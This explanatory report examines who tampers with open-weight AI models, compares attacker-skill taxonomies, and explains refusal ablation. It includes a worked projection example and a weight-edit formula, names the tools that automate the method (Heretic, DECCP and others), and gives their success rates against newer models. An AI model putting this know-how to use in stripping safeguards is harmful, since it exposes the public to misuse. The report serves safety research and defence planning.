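# Who tampers with open-weight AI models: skill levels, real populations and the choice of which attackers to defend against

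## What is tampering with an open-weight model, and why does it matter who does it?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. The parameters, or weights, are numbers that a developer's training software adjusts repeatedly until the model produces useful output. Once training ends, they hold everything the model has learned. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) compares them to the knobs and dials of a machine. The larger of the two gpt-oss models that OpenAI released in August 2025 has 116.8 billion parameters, which fit in a file of roughly 65 gigabytes, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

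Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek are also available as downloads. Sites called model hubs, such as Hugging Face and the Ollama library, host the files. People often call such models "open source", but this usually overstates how open they are, since most developers publish the weights but not the training data or training code. The weights of a closed model stay on the developer's servers, and users can only send requests and receive answers.

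### What a developer gives up

A company that keeps its weights private controls access to the model, so it can screen requests and answers, watch for patterns of abuse, close accounts and replace a faulty version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o, a closed model that OpenAI updated in April 2025. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one. OpenAI cannot do this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which by the paper's count is downloaded from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

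A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but whoever runs the model decides whether to switch it on. The developer also can't monitor how the model is used, because it runs on someone else's computer and no record of its use reaches them. A hub can partly recall a model by deleting its page. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by over 100 experts, think this puts a significant barrier in front of many casual malicious users. It does much less against a motivated person, who can look for a copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere. OpenAI concedes in its model card that determined attackers could retrain the model for harm after release, and that the company could neither add protections nor revoke access.

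Developers accept these losses because open weights have benefits. Researchers can examine the model directly, a hospital or a law firm can run it without sending confidential data to anyone else, and speakers of a small language can adapt it for themselves.

### Refusing and not knowing

After releasing an open-weight model, a developer can count only on the protections it built into the weights. A safeguard for such a model is therefore something inside the model that is meant to prevent harmful use. Developers build safeguards in quite different ways, and the method greatly affects how hard they are to undo.

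Late in a model's development, the developer trains it to refuse dangerous requests. By then the model can already discuss, for example, how a toxin works, and the refusal training leaves that knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Jain and colleagues, who argue that such late training typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain intact.

The other approach is to filter the text a model learns from before training it. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their strictest filter dropped every document that contained several terms from a blocklist of biological vocabulary, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. The resulting models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests and poorly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons.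 Such a model may not refuse a dangerous question, but it lacks much of the information needed to answer it. The model can still use that information if someone pastes it into the request or connects the model to a search tool.

Filtering also has to be thorough. OpenAI screened the training data of gpt-oss for hazardous biology and roughly halved several biology datasets. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with an OpenAI model whose data had not been halved in the same way and found no substantial effect on biological ability.

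Unlearning, in which a developer tries to delete a body of knowledge from a finished model, falls between these two. An unlearned model can do as badly as a filtered one on ordinary tests, but it often retains more of the knowledge.

### What counts as tampering

Tampering means changing a model's weights or activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a request) so that a safeguard fails. This definition follows *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which distinguishes such changes from attacks through the model's input. A prompt that gets a model to give a forbidden answer is therefore not tampering. Such prompts also work on closed models, and they leave the model unchanged, whereas a change to the weights lasts and is present in every copy made afterward. The glossary of the *International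 AI Safety Report* uses "tampering" differently, to mean secret interference with a system during its development.

The most common way to change a model's weights is fine-tuning, which means training a released model further on new data. A tamperer may also edit the weights directly. Neither requires bad intent. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points to evidence that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safety training. Some people therefore weaken safeguards without knowing it.

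A derivative is a model made from another by fine-tuning, editing, merging or compression. Many derivatives are made for reasons unrelated to safety. Quantization, for example, stores the weights at lower precision so that the model fits on ordinary hardware. At 16 bits per parameter, a common precision, the larger gpt-oss model would need about 234 gigabytes. OpenAI stored most of its weights at 4.25 bits, which reduced the file to 65 gigabytes and let the model fit on a single high-end graphics processor. The smaller gpt-oss model runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, so a good laptop can run it. People quantize models for convenience, generally not to remove refusals, but Che and colleagues cite work in which quantization alone restored some of what unlearning had suppressed.

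### Three things an attacker may want

"Removing the safeguards" can mean several different projects, and they call for very different people.

The simplest aim of tampering is to stop a model from refusing requests. The knowledge is already in the weights, so the attacker only has to remove the refusals. This can be done by fine-tuning or by refusal ablation, an edit that removes the internal signal behind refusals. Ready-made software now automates the process. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) describes a test in which the Financial Times removed a Llama model's refusals in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware.

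Another kind of attacker wants to restore knowledge that the developer removed. This takes text on the subject and some competence at fine-tuning, and how much of each depends on the method of removal. Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to a Llama model that had scored 70% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing gives 25%. The best version from each method scored between 24% and 32%. For seven of the eight methods, the most effective form of tampering brought the score back to between 57% and 71%, and they report that as few as 16 steps of fine-tuning (a step being one round of adjustment to the weights) can undo leading methods. With the eighth, the score reached only 36%, but the method had damaged the model so badly that it struggled to write fluently. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues held out far longer, against up to 10,000 steps and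 300 million tokens of relevant text (a token being a word or a piece of one). That makes sense if the models had little knowledge to recover, since the attacker would then mostly have to teach them the subject.

The third aim is to teach a model a harmful skill that the original never had. Wallace and colleagues, all at OpenAI, tried to find out how far this could go with gpt-oss before its release. They imagined an adversary with machine-learning expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training by reward), the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of roughly seven figures in US dollars. They note that a novice probably could not have assembled some of the datasets. Their best biology model improved substantially on many tests, partly because it no longer refused, but it still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

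Wallace and colleagues deliberately assumed a strong attacker because they wanted an upper bound, so someone with a narrower goal might need far less than that budget. They also used a model from 2025, and a stronger starting model could leave an attacker with less to teach. The order of difficulty still seems solid, ranging from minutes with a downloaded tool to work that requires a specialist team.

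### Who does the work, and who gets the result

The person who tampers with a model and the person who uses it for harm need not be the same. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) traces how models without refusals travel from Hugging Face into programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, and four roles come out of it:

- A producer removes the safeguards from a model and publishes the result.
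- A redistributor converts and republishes models that others have modified, for example by quantizing them.
- A builder of applications puts such a model behind a chat window, a messaging bot or a hacking tool.
- An end user types the requests.

One person can hold several roles, but most do not seem to. By 10a Labs' count, only 24% of producers also redistribute.

An invented case shows how the roles connect. A company releases a model that refuses to write malicious software. Marta, an engineer who finds refusals patronising, removes them one evening and uploads her version to Hugging Face. A volunteer who converts popular models in bulk quantizes it and posts the smaller file. A student then writes a free chat program that downloads this file during installation. Dean, who has never written code, sees the program recommended on a forum and installs it on his laptop. He asks for software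 that will lock his former employer's files, and the model starts writing it.

Dean hasn't tampered with anything, and may not know that the model ever had a safeguard. Marta has never heard of him, and the company that trained the model can't see either of them. One capable person tampered with the model once, and Dean and everyone else who installed the program could use the result. Tse and colleagues make the general point that a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and release it again, and people without skill can then run it.

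Marta's edit made the model willing to write malicious software but no better at it, so Dean is still limited by the original model's ability. If he had wanted biological knowledge that the company had filtered out of the training data, her edit would have given him a cooperative model with little of that knowledge, and he would have had to wait for someone with the data and patience to add it. Dean's laptop can also run only a small model. Tse and colleagues point out that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise just to operate, which for now concentrates the risk from those models among well-resourced actors.

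### Resistant to whom?

Developers and researchers increasingly describe safeguards as tamper-resistant, meaning that they should survive changes to the model or make such changes difficult. The term is incomplete unless it specifies the attacker. Casper and colleagues state that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so a defence can at most make the work sufficiently onerous. Work that is onerous for a hobbyist with one graphics card may be routine for a funded laboratory. For example, *Deep Ignorance* reports resistance to tampering with up to 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text. Marta probably couldn't gather that much, but a state weapons programme very likely could. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) makes the general point that one cannot understand a security claim about a language model without knowing which adversary it assumes.

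Bengio and colleagues write that many users will lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards from an open-weight model, and that the concern is with highly motivated malicious actors. This is a plausible description of who modifies models, but a less reliable guide to who ends up with a modified one. It more or less combines skill, motive and harmful use in one actor, when they can belong to three different people. Marta had no malice, and once she had done her part, Dean needed neither skill nor much persistence.

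This changes what a defender must aim for. If the worry is that many people like Dean will have an unrestrained model, the safeguard must withstand the most capable person who is willing to publish, whatever that person's reasons. If the worry is a single group that tampers in private for its own use, the safeguard must withstand what that group can do with its own staff and budget, and what circulates on the hubs matters less. Defenders need evidence about who the attackers are and what they can do to choose between these targets, or to decide that one is out of reach.

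## How can attackers be graded by skill and resources?

A defender needs a way to rank attackers before saying which ones a safeguard stops. Security researchers have produced several rankings, mostly for other purposes. Some are based on skill and others on money or organisation, so the same person can be near the bottom of one and near the top of another.

### RAND's five operational capacities

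Much later work starts from a scale that the American research organisation RAND (2024) published in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Its researchers wanted to know what it would take to stop someone from stealing the weights of a closed model. They interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff at AI companies, and sorted attacks into five "operational capacities", OC1 to OC5. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the same organisation on protecting research know-how, still use these definitions:

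| Level | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with some limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure, or an insider's access |
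| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources such as legal cover |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of what is public | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades |

The figures are rough ceilings. Attackers at each level can also do whatever those at lower levels can, and the budget grows ten- or a hundredfold at every step. RAND acknowledges that a single scale hides differences in attackers' funding, expertise, staff, equipment and inside access, but it uses one because companies and governments need to match levels of security to levels of attacker.

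The loss of detail is clearest at OC3, which groups a ten-person criminal gang with a disgruntled employee who has little money but can already open the right files. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, even though the measures differ. In effect, the levels group attackers by the investment needed to keep them out.

That makes sense for a company guarding a network. RAND lists 38 routes a thief could use to get closer to the weights, including cracking passwords, bribing staff, planting a job candidate and breaking in with weapons. Experts helped its researchers rate the feasibility of each route from 1 to 5 for each level of attacker. Eight routes were probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a state differs from a criminal gang on this scale partly because it has more routes available.

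Anyone can download an open-weight model, so attackers don't have to break in to get one. RAND left such models out of its study because guarding a copy would achieve nothing. Insiders lose their one advantage, because everyone has the same access. Informants, hacking infrastructure and legal cover also do little for someone who wants to retrain a model on their own computer.

The scale's remaining measures, which are people, time and money, also need reinterpreting. The lower levels count people with expertise in information security, but a tamperer needs machine-learning skill and, for some aims, knowledge of a subject such as biology. The amounts also fit tampering poorly. The Financial Times's test on a Llama model took under ten minutes, while the scale allows an amateur several days. Wallace and colleagues assumed a roughly seven-figure budget for gpt-oss. That budget belongs in OC4,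 the level of leading state-sponsored hacking groups, but their scenario doesn't require a hundred staff or a state's protection.

### What developers write about attackers

AI companies describe attackers more loosely than RAND does. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, surveyed the twelve developers that had published frontier safety policies by 21 April 2026. In these policies, companies say which dangerous abilities they will look for in their models and what they will do if they find them. Zhang collected every phrase describing an attacker who might use a model for hacking or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

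The start-up Magic gives one of the fullest descriptions of an attacker. For attacks on critical infrastructure, it imagines a malicious actor at the level of a talented computer-science undergraduate, who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Amazon describes "a non-subject matter expert" for weapons and someone with an undergraduate's understanding of the field for hacking. Anthropic mentions people with undergraduate science degrees and, for novel weapons, "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", but describes no attacker for hacking. Meta distinguishes small cells of low or moderate skill from well-resourced groups of highly skilled people. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker for either weapons or hacking.

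Zhang objects that labels such as "low skilled" and "well-resourced" are often used without explaining where one ends and the next begins. This matters because several of the companies that use them also promise realistic testing. Microsoft, for example, wants its testers' efforts to reflect real attackers' resources. Nobody can check such a promise without knowing which attacker the company has in mind. Zhang asks whether a tester should count a model as capable if it succeeds once in five attempts or once in a hundred, and the answer depends on how much time and money the attacker can spend on failures. Two companies may also appear to measure the same risk when they have assumed quite different attackers.

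The descriptions in Zhang's table hardly mention tampering. Only those from G42, an Emirati company, mention fine-tuning. OpenAI described a tamperer at length for gpt-oss, but in the separate paper by Wallace and colleagues.

In a policy passage that Zhang quotes, Google DeepMind argues that the people who would gain most from a model's help with such weapons have low to medium resources, and are therefore unlikely to pose a substantial threat of stealing it at the level of OC3. This reassurance depends on the weights staying private, because the same people can download an open-weight model.

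The companies in the table are mostly known for closed models, although Meta, Google and OpenAI have also released open weights. Zhang finds that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely not disclosed which attackers they worry about. These developers have the least control over their models after release, so they have the most reason to think about attackers beforehand, though they may do so privately.

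The table is a snapshot, and companies revise their policies often. Anthropic's and Meta's latest versions were less than three weeks old when Zhang compiled it, and Magic's dated from July 2024, so some of the wording may have changed since. At least one open-weight developer has also become more forthcoming. Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues jointly with Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety and governance. They name "at least four" relevant types of actor:

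- Ordinary users do not modify weights. They rely on existing software for running models, published jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) and other off-the-shelf bypass tools.
- Skilled developers work on a single machine with public tools for editing and fine-tuning. These include LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to the weights and leaves the original ones alone.
- Professional teams can fine-tune a whole model, edit it and build agents around it, meaning systems in which the model carries out tasks by itself.
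- Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to those of a developer's own team.

This list suits tampering much better than RAND's levels, because its types differ in what they can do to a model they already have. Tse and colleagues also point out that an open-weight release exposes a model to all of these types at once, and the developer can't choose which ones get access. Z.AI could still choose who had access to GLM-5.3 before it published the weights. It let vetted security partners examine the model first, then widened access, and released the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

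The list has no figures, however, so a reader can't tell how large a professional team is or how much money makes an actor well-resourced. It also leaves out almost all knowledge of subjects other than AI. A microbiologist and a web designer with the same computer and tools would count as the same type, although the microbiologist is much closer to being able to misuse a biology model.

### Keeping skill apart from money

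Cybersecurity specialists have long recorded attackers' skill and resources separately. They exchange information about attackers in STIX, a standard language maintained by the standards body OASIS Open. *Threat Actor Sophistication*, a part of that standard, lists seven levels of skill: none, minimal, intermediate, advanced, expert, innovator and strategic. They range from a complete novice to an attacker who can influence supply chains so that products reach buyers with vulnerabilities already in them. The list excludes resources because an innovative attacker may have very few, while someone of minimal skill may have those of an organised crime ring.

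STIX also has lists of attacker types, such as criminal or terrorist, and of attacker roles, such as writing malware or directing an attack. Zhang considers these lists useful mainly as labels for sharing intelligence, since their designers didn't intend them as a graded scale for setting up tests.

His own proposal grades an attacker on six attributes, each with four or five tiers:

| Attribute | Tiers, from lowest to highest |
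|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Basic: prompts a model through existing interfaces. Intermediate: runs and controls own models. Advanced: builds workflows around models. Expert: changes weights directly. Pioneer: achieves what the field thought impossible. |
| Prior domain knowledge | None; knows the concepts and can follow protocols; has some specific expertise; works and troubleshoots independently; has intuitive mastery |
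| Organisational capacity | One person or a cluster of up to four; about 4–12 people with informal leadership; 12–30 with defined roles; 30–100 with central command; 100 or more with institutional memory |
| Operational infrastructure | Public resources; restricted or institutional resources; own purpose-built facilities; large-scale facilities |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000; up to $50,000; up to $1 million; up to $10 million; more |
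| Time horizon | Under a day; up to a week; up to a month; up to six months; longer |

In principle this allows for 12,500 different attackers. Zhang based the financial and time tiers on records of real attacks. Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. In 2026 dollars, the September 11 attacks cost roughly $900,000, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its sarin programme. For the time tiers, he used 272 American terrorism cases with usable dates and data on how long hackers stay inside a network before someone notices (a median of 14 days in 2025). These figures cover whole attacks. Changing a model might account for a very small part of the money and time, or none if someone else has already published the changed model.

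Separate grades are most useful for attackers who are strong in some areas and weak in others. One of Zhang's two worked examples is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology, who acts alone with under $1,000 but has a university laboratory and several months. The other is a group of five criminals seeking quick money, who have up to $1 million and are more familiar with AI but know little about their targets. Someone using a single scale might call both "moderately capable", but Zhang would test a model's danger differently for each. The researcher already has the knowledge, so an evaluator should find out whether the model helps a trained biologist to plan. For the criminals, the evaluator should find out whether it supplies the knowledge they lack.

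The tiers are hard to apply, even for their author. Zhang describes the researcher as having minimal experience of AI beyond consumer interfaces, which sounds like his Basic tier, yet he scores the researcher as Intermediate. He also places the criminals, who rent their infrastructure, in a tier he defines by owning and controlling it. These small slips matter more if different companies are supposed to use the matrix to compare results than if it is only a rough description.

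### A hobbyist on the matrix

Open-weight models pose a larger difficulty. Suppose that Colin, an insurance clerk, is tired of AI models refusing his requests. He downloads a free program that removes refusals automatically and picks a small model from its menu. He has never written code and couldn't explain what the program did.

Colin gets the lowest grades on Zhang's matrix for time and money, because he needs only an evening and spends nothing. He also gets the lowest grades for organisation and infrastructure, because he acts alone with an ordinary computer and public software, and for domain knowledge, because he knows nothing about pathogens or hacking. But he is an Expert in technical sophistication, one step from the top. Zhang grades this by the most advanced way of working with AI available to a person, and puts changing the weights directly in the Expert tier. Zhang lists abliteration,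 another word for refusal ablation, as one way to do it. On this measure, Colin therefore outranks the five criminals, who are only Advanced.

Zhang could reply in two ways. He insists that no single attribute should decide how dangerous someone is, and Colin's other five grades are the lowest possible. He also calls the technical tiers "roughly cumulative", which suggests that an Expert should have the lower tiers' skills too. Colin can't build a workflow around a model, so perhaps he isn't an Expert. But then no technical tier in the matrix fits him, because none of the lower ones includes changing weights.

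Colin is hard to place on other scales too. On RAND's scale he belongs in OC1, but so does a hobbyist hacker with far more skill. In the list by Tse and colleagues, skilled developers modify weights and ordinary users don't, so Colin acts like a skilled developer without being one. STIX fits him best because its scale, as Zhang describes it, begins with people who use existing tools without understanding them. Even so, a low skill grade wouldn't show that he now has a model that doesn't refuse.

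Colin needs one grade for what he could do unaided, which is almost nothing, and another for what he can do with the tools available to him, which is to remove the refusals from any model the program can handle. Zhang comes close to this distinction when he writes that people in the Intermediate tier run their own models "rather than depending on external assistance". If Zhang had attached the same condition to the Expert tier, Colin wouldn't qualify for it.

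Unaided skill is a guide to who can respond to a new defence. As long as the program works, it makes no difference whether the skill is in Colin's head or in the software. But if a developer releases a model with a safeguard that the program can't remove, Colin is stuck until someone updates it. A person who understands the method can find out why the program failed and try something else, and may then publish the fix for Colin to use.

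The tools need their own grade because they can change much faster than people do. When a better program comes out, everyone in Colin's position can do more without learning anything. A claim about what unskilled people can do to a model therefore needs a date. A scheme that ties a skill level to a particular act, such as changing weights, will become outdated as soon as somebody automates that act.

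Confusing the two grades can also spoil a safety test. Zhang suggests that evaluators match their methods to the attacker, such as jailbreak prompts for someone in the Basic tier and fine-tuning for an Expert. This is reasonable for a closed model. With an open-weight model, it would mean testing a novice on the original version, with its refusals in place. A real novice could use a program like Colin's or download a copy with the refusals already removed. The evaluator would learn more by starting from such a copy and limiting the novice's knowledge, time and money.

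### A working scale for tampering

A scale for tampering can leave out everything to do with breaking in. It should separate people by what they can do to a model without ready-made software, and then allow for what an organisation or a government adds. Five steps cover most of the cases that matter:

- An end user runs a model as someone else published it and does not change its weights.
- A tool user changes a model's weights with ready-made software and could not do so without it.
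- A skilled individual can fine-tune or edit a model unaided, and can work out what went wrong when a method fails.
- An organised group is several people who share the work, money and data, and at least one of them has the abilities of a skilled individual.
- A state programme has a government's money, staff and data behind it, and can continue for years.

In the invented case of Marta and Dean, Dean is an end user. Marta could be a tool user or a skilled individual, depending on how she removed the refusals. The published model might be identical either way, so someone who examines only the file may not be able to tell which she was.

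The steps have no sharp financial limits, but the existing schemes suggest rough ones. A skilled individual might spend up to about $10,000, RAND's ceiling for a lone professional. An organised group could spend between that and several million dollars, a range that would include the adversary Wallace and colleagues imagined. Wealth alone doesn't move a group up a step. A ransomware gang that downloads a safety-stripped model and uses it unchanged counts as an end user, however much it has earned. It reaches the organised-group step once it recruits someone who can modify models, and money matters largely because it makes such recruitment possible.

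Motive and subject knowledge don't affect the step either, so they need to be stated separately where they matter. A tool user may be a bored clerk or a terrorist. An end user may be a trained microbiologist, who could get more out of a model without safeguards than the engineer who removed them.

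## How much skill does it take to remove a model's refusals?

Colin's program works because refusal takes a fairly simple form inside many chat models. Arditi and colleagues showed this in 2024, and *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) traces the current removal tools to their finding. As a chat model processes a request, each of its layers reads and adjusts a list of numbers, often several thousand long. These numbers are among the model's activations. Arditi and colleagues tested 13 models and found that one pattern in the activations largely controlled refusal. Adding the pattern made a model refuse, while removing it made the model answer requests it would otherwise have turned down and left most of its other behaviour intact.

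### Taking a direction out of a model

The list of numbers is a vector, which one can picture as an arrow, and the pattern is a direction in which the arrow can point. To estimate this direction, a researcher gives the model harmful and harmless requests, averages the activations for each group, and subtracts one average from the other.

In a two-dimensional example, suppose the harmful requests average (4, 5) and the harmless ones average (1, 1). The difference is (3, 4), an arrow of length 5. Dividing by 5 gives the refusal direction, r = (0.6, 0.8), which points the same way but has length 1.

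Now suppose that a new request produces the activation x = (2, 1). The amount of r in it is the dot product r·x = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting that amount gives

x − (r·x)r = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6).

The dot product of this result with r is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so nothing along the refusal direction remains. The part of x at right angles to r is unchanged. Mathematicians call this projecting r out of x.

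One could do this subtraction every time the model runs, but refusal ablation makes it permanent by changing the weights. If W is a table of weights whose output goes into the running list, the edited table is W′ = W − r(rᵀW), which is the same subtraction applied to each column of W. The edited table's output contains nothing along r, whatever the input. The finished model is the same size as the original and needs no extra software, so anyone who downloads it can run it like any other model.

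The edit can also do damage. In the toy example, the harmless average, (1, 1), has a component of 1.4 along r, so ordinary requests also use that direction, and the edit removes that component along with the refusals. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) describes several later variants that try to spare the harmless part or keep the overall size of the weights unchanged.

Refusal probably involves more than a single direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and found that they pointed different ways. Refusals on safety grounds were closer to one another than to refusals of requests that were too vague or beyond the model's abilities. Yet pushing models along any of these directions gave much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing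 harmless ones. Removing a direction left other components of refusal in place. These findings mostly favour tamperers, because a rough estimate of one direction can be enough to remove much of a model's refusal behaviour, though some refusals may remain.

### How the decisions moved into software

Before 2024, people usually removed a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on examples of compliance, so they had to choose the training data and decide how to train the model. Ablation made both decisions unnecessary because it involves no training and no harmful answers. Young says it requires a few hundred contrasting prompts and a single graphics processor.

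In 2024, someone using the research method still had to choose where to measure the direction, which differs from layer to layer, and how much of it to subtract. Too weak an edit leaves the refusals in place, and a badly chosen one can make the model repeat itself or produce nothing. A person needed some experience to recognise what had gone wrong and try something better.

Hobbyists soon wrote tutorials and packaged the method as scripts. One library, by a programmer known as FailSpy, records the activations and identifies the layer where the refusal direction is strongest. Another tool, DECCP, scans the layers similarly and works through the model in compressed pieces to save memory. People who used these scripts no longer had to work out how to compute the direction or find the layer by trial and error, but they still had to find a script that supported their model and judge whether the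 result was any good.

Heretic, which the programmer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released in late 2025, automates most of that judging. It makes dozens of trial edits, varying the direction, the layers and the strength. It scores each one by how many harmful requests the model still refuses and how far its responses to harmless requests have drifted from the original model's, and an optimiser uses the scores to pick the next trial. The user doesn't have to choose the layers or strength, or know what values would be sensible. According to WXXI News, two lines of instructions are enough to start it. The search ends with several candidates, some with fewer refusals and others with less drift, and the user still has to choose among them.

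In 2026 Weidmann changed Heretic's default method to arbitrary-rank ablation (ARA), which doesn't look for a refusal direction. For each part of the model it edits, ARA calculates a change that makes the outputs for harmful requests resemble those for harmless requests, while keeping the latter as they were. By then some tools removed one direction and others removed several, and researchers disagreed about which account of refusal was right, but ARA's users don't have to decide between them.

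### What the tools achieve

Young (2025) tested four tools for removing refusals (Heretic, DECCP, FailSpy's library and ErisForge) on 16 chat models with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters, using each tool's recommended settings. For three of the models, he also compared scores on school math problems before and after the edit.

| Tool | Models it processed, out of 16 | Time per model | Average change in mathematics score |
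|---|---|---|---|
| Heretic | 16 | About 45 minutes | −7.8 points |
| DECCP | 11 | About 2 minutes | −0.1 points |
| ErisForge | 9 | Up to about 20 minutes | −0.3 points |
| FailSpy's library | 5 | Not given | Not given |

The coverage figures somewhat exaggerate the differences, because Young did not test every combination. But FailSpy's library depends on other software that has to support each model explicitly, and that software did not support ten of the models, so anyone using one of those would have had to write code or find another tool. Heretic worked even on a model with a design quite unlike the others'. DECCP also needed less memory, under 8 gigabytes on the graphics processor, compared with 16 to 24 for methods that load the model at full precision.

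Heretic's poor average in mathematics comes mainly from one model, Yi-1.5-9B, which fell from 71% to 52% after Heretic edited it. DECCP's version of that model scored slightly higher than the original. None of the tools did much harm to Mistral-7B's mathematics. These results don't show that the quicker tools are better, because Young reports remaining refusals only for Heretic. DECCP and ErisForge may have preserved the models' mathematics partly by removing less of the refusal behaviour. Each result also comes from a single run.

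Heretic's results varied widely between models. Out of 100 harmful requests, the edited Zephyr-7B refused 2, the edited Llama 3.1 8B refused 24, and the edited StableLM-2-12B still refused 54 after the longest search, at 109 minutes. Someone who ran the program on its defaults could therefore get anything from an almost fully compliant model to one that still refused about half the requests, at least by Young's count.

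The Financial Times's test in May 2026 is closer to an ordinary user's situation. Its journalists used Heretic on Meta's Llama 3.3 and, in under ten minutes and without specialist hardware, got a model that answered questions the original had refused, including one about the toxicity of ricin. The article, as republished in the Irish Times, doesn't give the model's size, the computer used or a refusal rate. Young's search on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B took 33 minutes on a data-centre processor, which suggests that the journalists used a short search, a small or compressed model, or faster software. The test is good evidence that someone outside the field can get a working result from Heretic, but it doesn't show how often people succeed or how thoroughly the refusals were removed.

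### Do newer models resist better?

If developers are getting better at safety training, a tool that worked on last year's models might fail on this year's. Weidmann thinks this has happened to the older methods. When he introduced ARA, he wrote that they tend to be "woefully inadequate" on the latest models, and that ARA does best on those models. Weidmann, a programmer, was describing his own software without independent review, and Young tested it in his 2026 study.

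He took five pairs of models, each an older and a newer release from the same family, and edited all ten with Heretic 2.0. For each model and method, he allowed 100 trial edits and set a limit on drift. He then gave the edited models 972 harmful requests that had not been used in the search, and used WildGuard, a model built to label refusals and harmful answers, to identify the refusals. The table gives the percentage of requests refused by the older and then the newer model of each pair when unedited, after a refined edit of a single direction, and after ARA.

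| Pair | Unedited | Single direction | ARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | 77, 90 | 4, 14 | 6, 40 |
| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | 88, 89 | 45, 40 | 27, 1 |
| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | 83, 84 | 4, 65 | 13, 11 |
| Mistral Small 2409, Mistral Small 3.2 | 56, 74 | 7, 4 | 5, 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | 72, 89 | 14, 18 | 5, 19 |

Newer models are not consistently more resistant to having their refusals removed. The OLMo pair fits Weidmann's account well, since the single-direction edit mostly failed on the newer model and ARA did not. In the larger Qwen pair, however, ARA was the method that did much worse on the newer model. Neither method did worse on the newer Mistral Small release, although that model refused more before editing.

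These differences are less certain than they look in the table. When Young repeated the searches on the two smallest models from a different random starting point, the refusal rate typically changed by about 9 percentage points, and once by 25. The apparent increase in resistance to ARA between the two also disappeared. He ran each search on the larger models only once. The newer OLMo model's increased resistance to single-direction edits was the only change between generations that stood out from this noise under both of his estimates of the noise.

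Even that resistance doesn't protect the model much. Young also tested eight edited versions of these models that other people had already published, and four refused fewer requests than his own best version of the same model. For Olmo-3.1-32B, the published version refused 0.7% of requests and his best refused 10.8%. For Qwen3.8-27B, the figures were 1.4% and 14.0%. The published versions had drifted further from the originals than his, but their average scores on ability tests were within a percentage point of the originals'.

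Young's figures are therefore best read as what a tool achieves within a fixed number of attempts and a fixed limit on drift. A person who makes more attempts, or has better luck, can do better. Some of the gap is probably chance, because one published version of Qwen3.8-27B, made with the same default method Young used, refused 26% while his refused 40%. The makers' skill may also explain part of the gap.

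### Counting refusals

All of these results depend on deciding whether a response is a refusal. Tools such as Heretic do this by looking for phrases like "sorry" or "I cannot". This is quick enough to repeat over thousands of responses during a search, but it can miss a refusal that uses none of the listed phrases, or count a response as a refusal because it warns that something is illegal before explaining how to do it.

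An unreviewed comparison posted to the Heretic project found 3 to 5 refusals per 100 requests when it searched responses for keywords, but more than 33 when a language model judged them. If this were typical, many "uncensored" models would be far less compliant than their makers claim. Young found the opposite in 2025, with keywords overcounting refusals. He checked 900 responses from six edited models with a separate classifier, a program trained to tell refusals from disclaimers. Keyword matching flagged about 28% of the responses as refusals, while the classifier flagged about 4%. For Qwen2.5-7B, keyword matching flagged half of the responses and the classifier flagged none. Most of the 42 refusals per 100 that the study had earlier recorded for Heretic on that model may therefore have been answers with warnings attached.

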